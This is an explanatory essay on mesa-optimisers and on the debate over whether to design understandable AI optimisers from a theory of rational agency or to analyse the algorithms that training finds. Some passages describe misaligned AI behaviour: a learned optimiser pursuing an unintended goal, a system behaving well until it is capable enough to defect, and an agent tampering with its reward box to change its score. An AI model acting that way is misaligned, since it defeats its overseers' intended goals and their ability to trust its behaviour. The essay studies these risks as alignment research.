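# Designing understandable internal optimisers: theories of rational agency or the analysis of working algorithms

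## What is the disagreement, and who is on each side?

An internal optimiser, called a "mesa-optimiser" or "inner optimiser" in many papers, is a part of a trained machine learning system that itself searches for outputs or actions scoring well on some objective. Training a system to perform well can produce such a search without anyone programming it. AI safety researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, disagree about how to understand these optimisers. Some want to start by developing a theory of rational agency, a general account of how an agent should form beliefs and choose actions. Engineers could then design the optimiser to follow a known method. Others would analyse the algorithms that training finds.

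### How training can produce an optimiser

A neural network is in effect a long formula containing adjustable numbers, called weights. Programmers choose a loss, a number that measures how bad the network's outputs are, and let a procedure called gradient descent set the weights. The procedure computes how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Suppose a network had a single weight w and the loss were (w − 3)². At w = 0 the loss is 9 and its slope is −6. A step of one tenth of the slope moves w to 0.6, where the loss is 5.76, and the next step moves it to 1.08. In large models, gradient descent adjusts billions of weights at once.

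Training does not produce a description of the algorithm that the finished weights carry out. That algorithm may be a collection of rules of thumb, or it may be a search. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside the system. Gradient descent fits this definition because it searches through possible weights, and they call it the base optimiser. A trained network that fits the definition is a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" is Greek for below). The two can have different objectives, because programmers specify the base optimiser's objective, while the mesa-optimiser's is whatever happened to be associated with good performance during training.

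Why would training ever favour a search over rules of thumb? In tic-tac-toe it has no reason to, because a few simple rules give perfect play. Chess and Go branch too much for that, and the best programs for them in 2019 used a hand-written tree search guided by a network. Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model of the difference. An environment contains N situations, each of which needs its own policy. Training has P bits of optimisation power to spend, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidates. It can spend everything on tuning rules of thumb, which spreads P over all N situations. Or it can spend some amount f(x) on building a search that applies x bits afresh to whatever situation comes up. Each situation then receives

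(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. Take P = 1,000 and suppose a 10-bit search costs 200 bits to build. With 10 situations, rules of thumb alone get 100 bits per situation and the design with a search gets 90. With 1,000 situations the figures are 1 and 10.8. The balance tips at 20 situations, and beyond that a more varied environment only widens the gap.

The same paper gives reasons why training might not produce a search algorithm even where one would improve performance. Gradient descent moves in small steps that must each improve performance, or nearly so, and a half-formed search algorithm may not help at all. A penalty on computing time also favours ready-made rules over search. Hubinger and colleagues did not claim to have found a mesa-optimiser in any network that existed then. They thought it would be hard to tell whether a network was one, because researchers could see little of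 what networks compute and had no general, precise definition of "optimiser".

### Search, and behaviour that only looks like it

On this definition, whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal structure. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search; its designer did the optimising. Any system's behaviour maximises some objective, even if only a trivial one that assigns 1 to doing exactly what the system does and 0 to anything else. Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguish the behavioural objective, which an observer could infer from watching the system, from the mesa-objective, which the system's own algorithm uses.

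Their maze example shows why the separation matters. Programmers reward an agent for reaching a door, and every door in training happens to be red. An agent that searches for routes to doors will then score as well as one that searches for routes to red things. But in mazes with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the second agent will competently plan a route to the wrong place. Watching it in the original mazes would not have revealed this, and the programmers would have needed to know what it was searching for.

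A network without any search could make a similar mistake by following a crude rule of turning towards red. Search is a particular worry because it keeps finding effective actions in situations that training never covered. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system a coherent objective, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

### Expected utility and what a theory of agency adds

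Expected utility theory is the best-known part of a theory of rational agency. An agent following it gives each outcome a number for how good it is (its utility), weights each number by the outcome's probability given the action, adds up the results for each action, and takes the action with the highest total. Suppose carrying an umbrella has a utility of 6 whatever the weather, while leaving it at home has a utility of 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one. If the chance of rain is 30%, leaving it has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the agent should leave it. At 50%, leaving it has an expected utility of 5, so the agent should carry it. The two choices tie at 40%.

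Maximising expected utility is a clear rule for choosing once somebody has supplied the options, the probabilities and the utilities. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, point out that the rule does not specify which possible worlds the agent should consider, or how likely it should think each of them before seeing any evidence. It also does not specify how to score a world that the agent describes in terms of atoms when its goal concerns money, or people flourishing.

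*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, illustrates a further gap with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he affects it only through the controller. Expected utility theory suits him well, and so does AIXI, a mathematically defined ideal agent that needs unlimited computation to consider every computable environment. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot hold a complete model of it, and she has to reason about her own decisions as part of it.

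A simple choice shows the trouble this causes. Emmy can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. If she knows herself well enough to be certain she will take the $5, she can't calculate the expected utility of taking the $10, because conditioning on an event of probability zero means dividing by zero. Using logic instead of probabilities doesn't solve the problem. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that looks for proofs about what its actions lead to, and takes the $5 if it can prove that taking $5 yields $5 and taking $10 yields $0. Suppose a proof of this statement exists. The agent finds it and takes the $5. It is then false that the agent takes the $10, and in logic a false premise implies anything, including that taking the $10 yields $0. So the statement is true if it is provable. Löb's theorem says that if one can prove that a statement is true if provable, one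 can prove the statement itself. Given enough time, the agent therefore finds the proof and takes the $5 instead of the $10.

The banknote example matters because the standard account of rational choice gives no satisfactory answer to it, and any AI system that reasons about itself is in Emmy's position. Nobody expects a real system to fail in exactly this way. Researchers in this line of work want a successor to expected utility theory that covers such agents. Their list of open problems also includes internal optimisers. An agent that searches a rich enough space of possible solutions may accidentally find one that is itself an optimiser with different goals.

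### Principled or messy, ideal or existing

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described the disagreement as between "principled" and "messy" AI. Principled AI is based on theories like Bayesian probability, so its designers know what each part is for. Messy AI is whatever gradient descent or brute-force search finds.

Soares and Fallenstein argue for the principled kind by analogy with chess. Before anyone could write a practical chess program, they say, somebody had to describe the game as a tree of moves and replies that a player could in principle search to the end. Claude Shannon did so in 1950. The full tree is far too large to build, but it defines what a practical program has to approximate. In 1836, without that idea, Edgar Allan Poe had argued that no mere machine could play chess at all. Soares and Fallenstein want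 the same kind of foundation for general intelligence, so that an engineer could say which problem a system solves and why its approximations should work outside the test set, instead of relying on test results and intuition.

On the other side is Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose reasoning Taylor reported. In Christiano's view, safety researchers are a small part of the AI field and should not expect to out-invent the rest of it. If the most capable systems come from messy methods, unsafe systems will outcompete a safe one that avoids those methods. He therefore looked for ways to turn any effective technique into an equally effective safe one, or for a clear reason why that could not work. He also suspected that good reasoning is as untidy in its details as biology. If so, a theory of ideal reasoning would explain little about the reasoners that people actually build.

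Taylor's contrast is about which systems to build and make safe, and it leaves open how to study them. Christiano's own plan relied mainly on better training and human oversight, and someone could share his view of messy AI while doubting that anyone will ever reverse-engineer a large network. Analysing working algorithms is a further step, but the same argument supports it, because the optimisers that need understanding are the ones training produces.

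John Wentworth, an independent researcher, described a different division, this one among the theorists themselves, in *Theory of Ideal Agents, or of Existing Agents?*, an essay from 2019 or earlier. Some theorists want to design an agent, and others want to describe the agents that already exist. Designers need one design with the strongest possible guarantees and can ignore every agent that lacks them, while describers need results that hold for all existing agents and so must settle for weaker properties. Wentworth considered logical induction, a method from MIRI for assigning sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, a major step for design. It does little to explain bacteria or cats, which presumably don't use it. Wentworth himself wanted to describe existing agents, including organisms, markets and neural networks, and thought most of the MIRI researchers who worked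 on embedded agents were more interested in design.

Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, state a similar distinction, which they credit to Demski, in logical form. Building an agent from theory requires that people can understand and predict the behaviour of at least one advanced AI system. Predicting arbitrary agents requires that they can do this for every such system, which looks much harder. Matt MacDermott, who restated Wentworth's contrast in *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency*, was not convinced that one is simply a stronger version of the other. Writing a perfect chess program and summarising how an arbitrary program plays are different tasks, and a person could attempt the summary without knowing the rules. MacDermott's doubt seems justified, and it matters for internal optimisers because a theory good enough to build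 one would not automatically explain one that training had produced.

### The debate from 2014 to 2020

MIRI's technical agenda, the 2014 report by Soares and Fallenstein, introduced the name "highly reliable agent designs", or HRAD. HRAD covered four topics: models of the world for an agent that is part of it, decision theory, reasoning about logical facts the agent has not had time to work out, and trust in reasoners more intelligent than oneself. It makes up a large part of "agent foundations", the wider attempt to formalise what *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) calls "currently fairly fuzzy" concepts such as intelligence, agency and optimisation. Soares and Fallenstein concede that practice has often come before theory, but they claim that some of the theory has to come first where mistakes can kill people.

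Taylor, whose account came next, used "MIRI" to mean the shared view of three people there, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Benya Fallenstein and Nate Soares. In a companion piece she separated a system's top-level reasoning, which its designers understand, from the reasoning inside its learned parts. In the Go program AlphaGo, for instance, the tree search is top-level reasoning, while the trained policy network's computation happens inside a learned part. The three worried that skilled long-range planning would first emerge in the learned parts, along with a goal that nobody had chosen. Soares added a correction that readers of this debate often miss, which is that he expected people to be able to build a powerful system without first understanding good reasoning, and he saw this as the problem.

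Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the funder Open Philanthropy, published a critique of HRAD in 2017. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories were unsatisfying, and that people should be very worried about an advanced system if they had no convincing description of what it was doing. But he thought HRAD was unlikely to supply that description, and saw more promise in training systems to reason in ways that humans demonstrate or approve. He still wanted some work on HRAD to continue.

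Richard Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018, according to Issa Rice's wiki page *Something like realism about rationality*. He used it for the belief that intelligence is more like momentum, which physicists can capture in an equation, than like evolutionary fitness, which nobody can. Ngo was sceptical of that belief at the time, but he now holds something very close to it.

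Demski, who worked at MIRI, replied that Ngo had picked the wrong point of dispute. He granted that rationality might well be more like fitness, but said that biologists still need a theory of evolution. Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, answered that such an imprecise theory could not support much built on top of it. Shah agreed that people could learn more about ideal rationality, and partly agreed that this would help them build AI they understood better, but he doubted that it would happen in time to affect real systems. Demski was also pessimistic about the timing, but he was even more pessimistic about aligning AI without such understanding, so he worked as if there would be time.

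Rice (posting as riceissa, 2020), in *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*, then sorted the arguments into three cases for the theory, each with its own point of dispute. Several commenters on that post fitted neither camp. Ngo was keen on clarifying concepts but wanted the work to draw more on cognitive science than on logic. Wentworth said he was working towards the most ambitious goal on Rice's list, a theory for analysing any agent, and thought the problem directly solvable. Rob Bensinger of MIRI doubted that anyone would have such a theory while human-level AI was still new.

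Vanessa Kosoy, a theorist with her own research programme, proposed a ranked list of aims. The highest is a practical algorithm with a proof, or evidence nearly as solid, that it is aligned with human interests. The next is a practical algorithm modelled on an impractical one that has such a proof. Her example was deep Q-learning, a working method for training agents. It has no known guarantee of settling on a good answer, but its designers based it on an older method that does. Shah preferred these plans to HRAD because they concerned the system that people would eventually build.

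## How could a theory of rational agency make an internal optimiser understandable?

### What understanding an optimiser involves

Understanding a system here means being able to say why it acts as it does and to predict what it would do if circumstances changed. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, Intervention*, made the second ability central to explanation in general. A good explanation shows that an event was to be expected and also what would have happened if things had been different. For example, a formula for the strength of an electric field explains one measured value partly because it also gives the values that other conditions would produce.

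For an internal optimiser, the changes that matter most are ones that never came up in training. Daniel Filan's *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment* (2020) gives the extreme example of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number whose two prime factors nobody knew in 2020. No training data from that year could contain the factors, but they might become known later, and an optimiser could behave well until it encountered them. Developers who wait to observe the bad behaviour will find out too late, so Filan wants them to be able to judge a system by its structure before deploying it.

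Taylor's example of an algorithm that people understand in this way was minimax, the textbook method for two-player games. A minimax program assumes that the opponent will always make the reply that is worst for the program, and it picks the move with the highest payoff on that assumption. Suppose move A leads to a payoff of 3 or 5, depending on the reply, and move B leads to 2 or 9. The worst replies would give 3 for A and 2 for B, so the program chooses A.

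Anyone who knows the method can work out what the program would do with other payoffs. If B's lower payoff rises from 2 to 4, the program switches to B. If B's higher payoff rises from 9 to 900, the program still chooses A, because the opponent would never allow the 900. If A's higher payoff falls from 5 to 1, A is worth only 1 and the program chooses B. A person can do the same reasoning in their head. Taylor thought a theory of good reasoning could make AI in general understandable in this way, because the system would take an action for the same reason an idealised human would. Soares confirmed that this was close to his own thinking.

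Suppose training produces a network that also picks A. It may be running minimax, or it may pick A every time. Or it may average the payoffs as if the opponent replied at random, counting any payoff above 4 as 4. A is then worth (3 + 4) / 2 = 3.5 and B is worth (2 + 4) / 2 = 3, so the network picks A without taking the opponent's goals into account.

| Payoffs of A | Payoffs of B | Minimax | Random opponent, payoffs capped at 4 | Always A |
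|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or 5 | 2 or 9 | A | A | A |
| 3 or 5 | 4 or 9 | B | B | A |
| 2 or 2 | 1 or 9 | A | B | A |

Only the third game distinguishes minimax from the capped rule. However many games a tester adds, some other rule will fit the results. The rules also imply different goals. Suppose the opponent actually replies at random, and programmers correct the system's assumption about this. A system that valued the full payoffs would switch to B in the first game, since B averages 5.5 and A only 4, but the capped system would stay with A.

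The same problem affects any attempt to infer a goal from behaviour alone. If an observer doesn't know how an agent plans, several combinations of goal and planning method will explain the same choices, and favouring simpler explanations doesn't reliably identify the true one.

The explanation doesn't have to come from a designer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. If somebody found the part of the network that compares worst replies, they could make the same predictions as the author of a minimax program. The advantage of starting from theory is that the author has the explanation before there is any network to examine.

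It is also possible to understand an optimiser without predicting its every move. Kosoy pointed out that predicting a powerful optimiser's exact output usually takes another powerful optimiser, or far more computing time. Nobody could work through all of chess by hand, but a person could still say that a program running minimax to the end of every game would never choose a losing move when it had a drawing one. Useful predictions about advanced optimisers would probably be of this kind.

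### Soares on testing and early mistakes

Soares's argument for theory starts from the limits of testing. *MIRI's Approach* (2015) describes a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design a circuit to produce an oscillating signal. One resulting design did not use the capacitors, which human engineers consider essential. Instead, it used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Tests on a simulated board would have missed this unless somebody had thought to simulate radio. Soares expected much more capable search processes to find stranger solutions, and he wanted engineers to know how the search worked as well as how it scored.

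Soares uses probability theory as his example of what theory can add. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of a hypothesis by the strength of the evidence. Suppose a hypothesis starts at 1%, and the evidence is 100 times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Its probability rises to about 50%. But a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero, whatever the evidence. An engineer who knows this can check a system's priors for zeros and predict what the system will never learn. He thought that AI theory still lacked many such tools.

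To find the gaps, he asked what people still couldn't do with a computer the size of Jupiter. They know, in principle, how to make such a computer maximise a score that comes out of an indestructible box. It can try every program up to some size as a model of the box, keep those that fit what it has seen, and take the actions they predict will score highest. If the box were breakable, the computer would probably open it and change the score. People don't know how to make the computer produce as much diamond as possible. For that, it would have to look inside its own model of the world, find the carbon atoms and check their bonds. It would also have to keep the same goal after discovering that atoms are made of smaller particles. Designers likewise can't give an internal optimiser a goal about the world without some account of how its model represents the world.

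Soares admitted that neural network researchers could have got quite far without probability theory. The comparison is also hard to apply to a trained network, which has no explicit list of priors for an engineer to check for zeros. The engineer would know from the theory what to look for, but not where in the network to find it.

In a reply to Dewey's *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017), Soares also worried about small decisions that are hard to reverse. His example came from the programming language C, whose designers chose in the early 1970s to mark the end of a text with a zero byte (a "null-terminated string") instead of recording the length at the start. A program that copies such a text without first measuring it may run out of space and overwrite whatever comes next in memory. The choice was still causing security flaws decades later because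 so much software depended on it. Soares thought that a way of directing a system's reasoning at the right problem would be especially hard to add late in development.

He thought the code could contain some bugs, and he did not expect every flaw to be catastrophic. A serious flaw, he thought, would most likely either stop the system from working or misalign it in a way its developers could easily see. But they might then be unable to work out how to align it in a reasonable time.

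Dewey was more hopeful. If AI systems had serious problems because people lacked a theory of reasoning, he expected some of those problems to appear before the systems became extremely powerful, so that researchers could then work on the theory they needed. He accepted that some failures would not appear early, in particular those of a system that behaves well until it is capable enough to do otherwise. The C example shows that early choices can do serious harm, but it doesn't settle this disagreement, because C's designers already knew that they could store the length first. They needed more concern for security rather than a new theory.

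Ngo gives another reason to begin with theory in the discussion of his essay *What Just Happened* (2026). He thinks failure would do little harm, since researchers who never find the theory will at least not have spent money and computing power on systems they don't understand. But success could do harm. Wei Dai, who worked on decision theory for years, warned that this research might speed up AI capabilities more than safety. According to Rice and Manheim, this was one of Dai's reasons for giving it up.

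### Logical uncertainty

Soares's main example of what that theory should cover was logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has. Ordinary probability theory deals with questions like whether it will rain tomorrow, and it assumes that the reasoner has already worked out every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no real reasoner has done. For example, arithmetic fixes the thousandth decimal digit of the square root of 2, but someone who hasn't calculated it could sensibly give each of the ten digits a probability of 10%.

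A chess program that searches ten moves ahead faces logical uncertainty. The rules and the position determine who wins with best play, but the program doesn't have time to work this out, so it has to estimate how good the positions at the end of its search are. Any optimiser with limited time must do something like this. Soares argued that every system reasoning realistically about the physical world will face both logical uncertainty and ordinary uncertainty about the world, so people need to understand how it handles both to know what its search is optimising for.

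One objection is that training can deal with the problem without a theory, since a network can learn to guess well about chess positions or about whether mathematical statements are true. According to Taylor, supporters of theory think the explanation of what makes a guess good is then hidden inside the network. That is a fair answer if the aim is understanding, but it doesn't show that a network without such an explanation would be unsafe.

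Dewey asked Soares which failures the work was supposed to prevent. Soares replied that there was usually no simple match between a research problem and a particular failure. He expected a better understanding of reasoning to help with many failures at once, including deception and unstable goals. This makes his claim difficult to test, because critics can't check whether a given failure would have gone away. Dewey thought a theory of logical uncertainty was unlikely to be necessary for reliable AI, but he didn't rule it out.

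### Demski on relying on a few assumptions

Demski's argument does not depend on predicting an advanced AI in detail. He compared AI safety to computer security, where engineers want an argument that depends on few assumptions, each very likely. They don't usually need an exact model of the attacker, and a system that relied on one would be less secure.

The arithmetic supports him. If an argument needs three independent assumptions and each is 99% likely, there is a 97% chance that all three hold. With thirty such assumptions the chance is 74%, and if each is only 95% likely, it falls to 21%.

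Minimax is a good illustration, although Demski did not use it here. In the original game, choosing A guarantees a payoff of at least 3, provided that the payoffs are correct and the program has considered every possible reply. This holds whatever the opponent's intelligence or intentions, and an opponent's carelessness can only raise the payoff.

Kosoy makes a similar case for mathematical proof in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), which describes a programme to develop a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. A proof that a design is aligned would not give absolute certainty, but it would let people concentrate on whether the mathematical model's assumptions are true, instead of checking a long series of informal steps, any of which might hide an error.

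Shah replied to Demski that the assumptions must be about the system people actually build. Suppose a proof about an ideal agent rests on three assumptions that are each 99% likely, and engineers then train a network to approximate that agent. They need a fourth assumption, that the proven property also holds for the network. If that is only 50% likely, the argument is about 49% likely to hold, and improving the proof can raise this to at most 50%.

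The property must also survive any changes that the system makes to itself. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski regards a decision theory as in some sense inconsistent if it recommends switching to a different one. Causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes, is an example. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. By the time the agent chooses, the money is either there or not, so causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes. The predictor foresees this and leaves the closed box empty, so the agent gets only $1,000. But if the agent could rewrite its decision rule before the prediction, causal decision theory would recommend switching to a rule that takes only the closed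 box. Someone who knew only which theory the agent started with could therefore predict the wrong choice.

A decision theory that endorses itself would remove this source of surprise, but an optimiser with the wrong goal could be just as stable as one with the right goal. Demski's work therefore also covers when humans can justifiably trust the decisions of an AI that follows a particular proposal.

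### Understanding one agent, or every agent

These arguments ask for different amounts of theory. Rice's 2020 post separated three cases that people had often run together.

A modest theory of rational agency would make researchers less confused about things like agency and counterfactual reasoning, and so better at noticing, explaining and fixing problems. It could do this even if it remained imprecise. A more demanding theory would let people build an agent from the ground up using whatever methods are safest, even if most AI developers don't use those methods. The most ambitious theory would apply to any agent, so researchers could use it to predict roughly how a trained system would act.

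Building from the ground up requires only that people can understand and predict some system well enough, so one readable design would show that this is possible. Predicting any agent requires that they can do this for every system, and one unreadable network would show that they can't. Rice found MIRI researchers arguing for clearer concepts and for building from the ground up, but knew of none who defended their work as a way to predict every agent, though some critics seemed to think that they did.

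Kosoy considered the most ambitious case too ambitious, and cited a theorem by a different Rice, the logician Henry Gordon Rice, that no general procedure can decide questions about what arbitrary programs will do. For any program M, one could write an agent that is helpful while it runs M in the background but turns harmful if M ever stops. A procedure that could always tell whether such an agent stays helpful could also tell whether any program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to a network with a limited running time and a limited set of inputs, but checking every input would usually take far too long.

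Wentworth wanted a theory that covers any agent, but one weaker than a procedure that always gives the right answer. He compared it to statistical mechanics, which physicists use to predict the behaviour of large numbers of particles. In principle they could calculate everything from quantum mechanics, but in practice they could predict little of interest that way. Kosoy's objection does not rule out a theory of this kind, which would summarise what matters about a network that somebody can already describe weight by weight.

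The distinction favours theory-first design in one respect. Taylor noted that turning any unsafe AI into an equally capable safe one requires a method that works for every unsafe AI, so finding a single good system may be far easier. But that system would still face competition from unsafe ones. This competition worried Christiano, and it accounts for much of the pessimism about building from the ground up.

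The main objection to seeking clearer concepts is that they may be too far removed from real AI systems to help. Shah was happy with clear thinking that directly concerned AI safety, such as working out what is wrong with the claim that people could simply unplug a dangerous AI, but he thought most work on HRAD was less directly relevant. Rice and Manheim add that work on the safety of machine learning systems can also make people less confused, so the need for clarity is not by itself a reason to choose HRAD.

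Rice also wrote the whole dispute as a logical formula, in which theory deserves top priority if approaches based on machine learning are unpromising and at least one of the three cases succeeds. A promising alternative would therefore defeat the claim to top priority even if the theory worked, but theory could still be one useful line of research among several.

### Kosoy's three plans

Kosoy ranked three aims, which she called plans A, B and C. Plan A calls for a mathematical definition of alignment and a practical algorithm with a proof. Without a proof, the evidence should be about as strong as what cryptographers have for their systems. Most of what people know about such an optimiser would then come from its design.

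In plan B, where the proof is about an impractical algorithm, informal arguments and experiments have to show that the practical one is just as well aligned. Kosoy's example of deep Q-learning shows how a proof about one algorithm can fail to apply to a similar one. The older method, Q-learning, keeps a separate estimate of future reward for every action in every situation. Deep Q-learning replaces this enormous table with a neural network. Adjusting the network for one situation changes its estimates for others, so the proof for Q-learning no longer applies. Deep Q-learning still became a successful method, which shows that a theorem about one algorithm can help people design another. But people would want much better evidence that the two algorithms are alike before relying on that similarity for safety.

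Plan C requires rigorous models of all the ways in which a system might fail. It relies on informal arguments and experiments, rather than a proof, to show that a particular algorithm avoids them. Kosoy compared these models to the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a family of rules is by the largest number of data points that the rules can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "everything above this cut-off is positive" can label one point either way, but they can't label the lower of two points positive and the higher one negative, so their VC dimension is 1. A more flexible family can fit more of the random noise in its training data. People often can't calculate the VC dimension of a practical system, but the concept lets them reason more precisely about the mistake of fitting noise. The weakness of plan C is that it is hard to see how anyone would know that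 the list of failures was complete.

Kosoy wrote that a sane civilisation would not build human-level AI before plan A was ready, but that in practice people should use the best plan available by the time competing projects become too dangerous to ignore. A later note on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes active research in several directions, with more open problems ready to work on than researchers to work on them.

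### From a specification to a trained network

The most direct statement that better theory would help with internal optimisers comes from Buck Shlegeris, then at MIRI, in the Future of Life Institute's 2020 podcast *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*. He said it would be a shame if the only way to make powerful AI was to search through large networks for ones that contain optimisers. He suggested that if people understood optimisation well enough to program an optimiser directly, they might not need to create mesa-optimisers, and the problem of giving them the right goals might go away. Shah agreed that it would be better to build the optimiser and know what it was optimising for.

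Shlegeris also explained why this would require research into embedded agents. The standard definition of an optimiser gives it beliefs about every way the world could be, which an agent like Emmy in *Embedded Agency* can't have. Programmers who followed that definition would knowingly build in a false assumption.

Neither Shlegeris nor Shah was confident the plan would work. Shlegeris said he didn't really see how MIRI's work on agency would lead to a good alignment strategy, but he took some hope from the small group who had put mathematics on formal foundations, which might have looked just as impossible beforehand. Shah answered that many similar efforts had probably failed without anyone hearing about them, and he again doubted that the theory would be ready in time.

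Even a complete theory would not ensure that training produces what the theory specifies. Suppose programmers write the search themselves and train a network only to estimate payoffs. In the original game, if the network estimates B's lower payoff as 4 instead of 2, the program will choose B, and the opponent can then limit it to 2. The search has worked as intended, but the program is no longer guaranteed 3. Searching through more moves can make this worse, because the program tends to pick moves that the network overrates. The network may also contain an optimiser of its own.

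Programmers could instead train a whole network to imitate minimax, using a loss that compares its choices with the correct ones. If training included only the first two games in the table, the capped rule would score as well as minimax, so the loss would not favour either. Programmers could use the theory to see that they should add the third game. To know that the network had learned minimax, they would still need a way to examine it, or a training method that reliably produced the algorithm they wanted.

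Dewey had the same doubt about HRAD as a whole. Its results would reach practical systems only through approximations, which might lose the properties that made the theory attractive. This was one of several reasons he rated its value low. He gave HRAD about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if it matured while little other alignment research took place, and around 10% when he took other research into account.

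## Can a theory of rationality be precise enough to build on?

Dewey's worry about approximations would be less serious if a theory of agency were as exact as the best theories in physics, because engineers could then calculate how far a practical system would depart from the ideal one. In his 2018 essay on "realism about rationality", Ngo questioned whether such a theory exists, and much of the later argument about precision began as comments on that essay.

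### Momentum, fitness and electromagnetism

Momentum is mass times velocity. A 2 kg cart moving at 3 metres per second has a momentum of 6 kg m/s. If it hits a stationary 1 kg cart and the two stick together, the total momentum stays the same, so they move off at 2 metres per second. Predicting this requires only the carts' masses and velocities. Biologists constantly rely on the concept of evolutionary fitness, roughly the number of surviving offspring an organism can expect to leave, but Ngo pointed out that they can't write an organism's fitness as a simple function of its basic traits. The function would have to include all its genes, all its features and its whole environment.

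Ngo thought that realism about rationality, which treats intelligence as something that can be defined precisely, like momentum, made several other beliefs seem natural, such as that there is an ideal decision theory, or that contradictory preferences are bad even when they will never lead to bad consequences. He doubted this realism because intelligence is messy in humans, animals and neural networks. He admitted that people cope with many problems that evolution never prepared them for, which suggests that something general lies behind the mess. But animals can also thrive in new environments, and fitness is still hard to define precisely.

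Demski replied that a concept like fitness is good enough, pointing to how much biologists have built on it. His example was kin selection, the theory of why animals help their relatives. A gene for helping tends to spread if r × b > c, where r is how closely the helper and the relative are related, b is the number of offspring the relative gains, and c is the number the helper loses. Suppose the helper loses one offspring and the relative gains three. Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2, so r × b is 1.5, which is more than 1, and a gene for helping siblings spreads. First cousins have a relatedness of 1/8, so r × b is only 0.375, and a gene for helping cousins doesn't spread.

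Filan pointed to the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. In its simplest form, for a trait z that offspring inherit unchanged from parents who leave w offspring each, it is

change in average z = Cov(w, z) / average w

where Cov(w, z), the covariance, is the average of w × z minus the product of the two averages. Suppose half the birds on an island have 10 mm beaks and leave one chick each, and the other half have 12 mm beaks and leave three. The average of w × z is 23 and the product of the averages is 2 × 11 = 22, so the covariance is 1. Dividing by the average of two chicks gives a change of 0.5 mm. The equation is exact, but it doesn't explain why birds with longer beaks had more chicks. Biologists have to measure that.

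Shah accepted that a complicated input is no obstacle if people can estimate it well. A theory of agency could be exact in the same way, as expected utility theory already is. To apply such a theory to an internal optimiser, researchers would have to find the utilities and probabilities, or whatever plays their part, in the network.

Filan hoped for more than this, and expected a theory of bounded rationality (good reasoning with limited computing power) to be about as neat as electromagnetism. But electromagnetism needs measured inputs too. The force between two electric charges follows the same equation in water as in a vacuum, but is about 80 times weaker in water. Physicists had to study water to get that number.

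Demski doubted that bounded rationality would be so tidy. AIXI's conclusions depend on which programming language it uses to describe possible worlds, and he argued that a theory that accounted for running time would have to depend on the hardware too. Filan admitted that AIXI's dependence on a language troubled him, but he hoped that the amount of computation available could become another input to the theory. When Demski pressed him, Filan was unsure whether the theory would end up closer to electromagnetism or to the mathematics of population genetics.

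Filan said that if theories of rationality could be only as precise as theories of why England industrialised first, he would be more interested in studying deep learning by experiment. His own research relied on a separate belief, that real agents probably have an orderly internal structure that people can understand. Anyone who hopes to analyse trained networks needs some version of that belief, but doesn't need to expect a neat theory of ideal reasoning.

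Kosoy thought the comparison with momentum and fitness made little sense, because scientists often build successful mathematical models from fuzzy concepts, as economists do with demand. Even momentum lacks a strict definition in general relativity unless space and time flatten out at great distances, which they don't in the real universe. She expected an abstract theory of intelligence to help AI engineers in the way that complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require, helps people who design algorithms. Suppose a program has to check every subset of a list. A list of 20 items has about a million subsets, while a list of 60 has about 10¹⁸, which would take a computer 36 years to check at a billion a second. A programmer who knows complexity theory will look for short lists or special cases, even though the theory doesn't supply the best program for the problem.

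Kosoy compared alignment to cryptography. A cryptographer may prove that nobody can read a message without solving some very hard problem. Engineers still have to write the software and make sure the proof's assumptions hold on real machines, where an attacker might steal the key. The theory establishes what sort of guarantee is possible and what that guarantee depends on.

These comparisons assume that agency, like computation, has a simple mathematical core. *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025) made a similar comparison, noting that people invented programming languages that could express any computation before they built computers that could run them. An anonymous critic replied that computation may be a rare exception, because many intuitive ideas have resisted formalisation and people remember the few successes. The critic also noted that a proof that an algorithm is fast in theory can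 be useless in practice if the constants are enormous. Another commenter answered that most experiments fail too, so the failure rate of theories is a poor reason to reject the whole approach. That seems right, but it leaves open whether agency is one of the ideas that can be formalised.

### Does perfect rationality make sense?

In 2020 Ngo agreed that his original essay had conflated studying how something functions with discovering what it is. For example, physicists worked out how voltage, resistance and current are related before they knew that a current in a wire consists of moving electrons. Ngo had thought MIRI was trying to find out how intelligence functions, but Demski's comments persuaded him that it was first trying to find out what intelligence is. He thought people would eventually need both.

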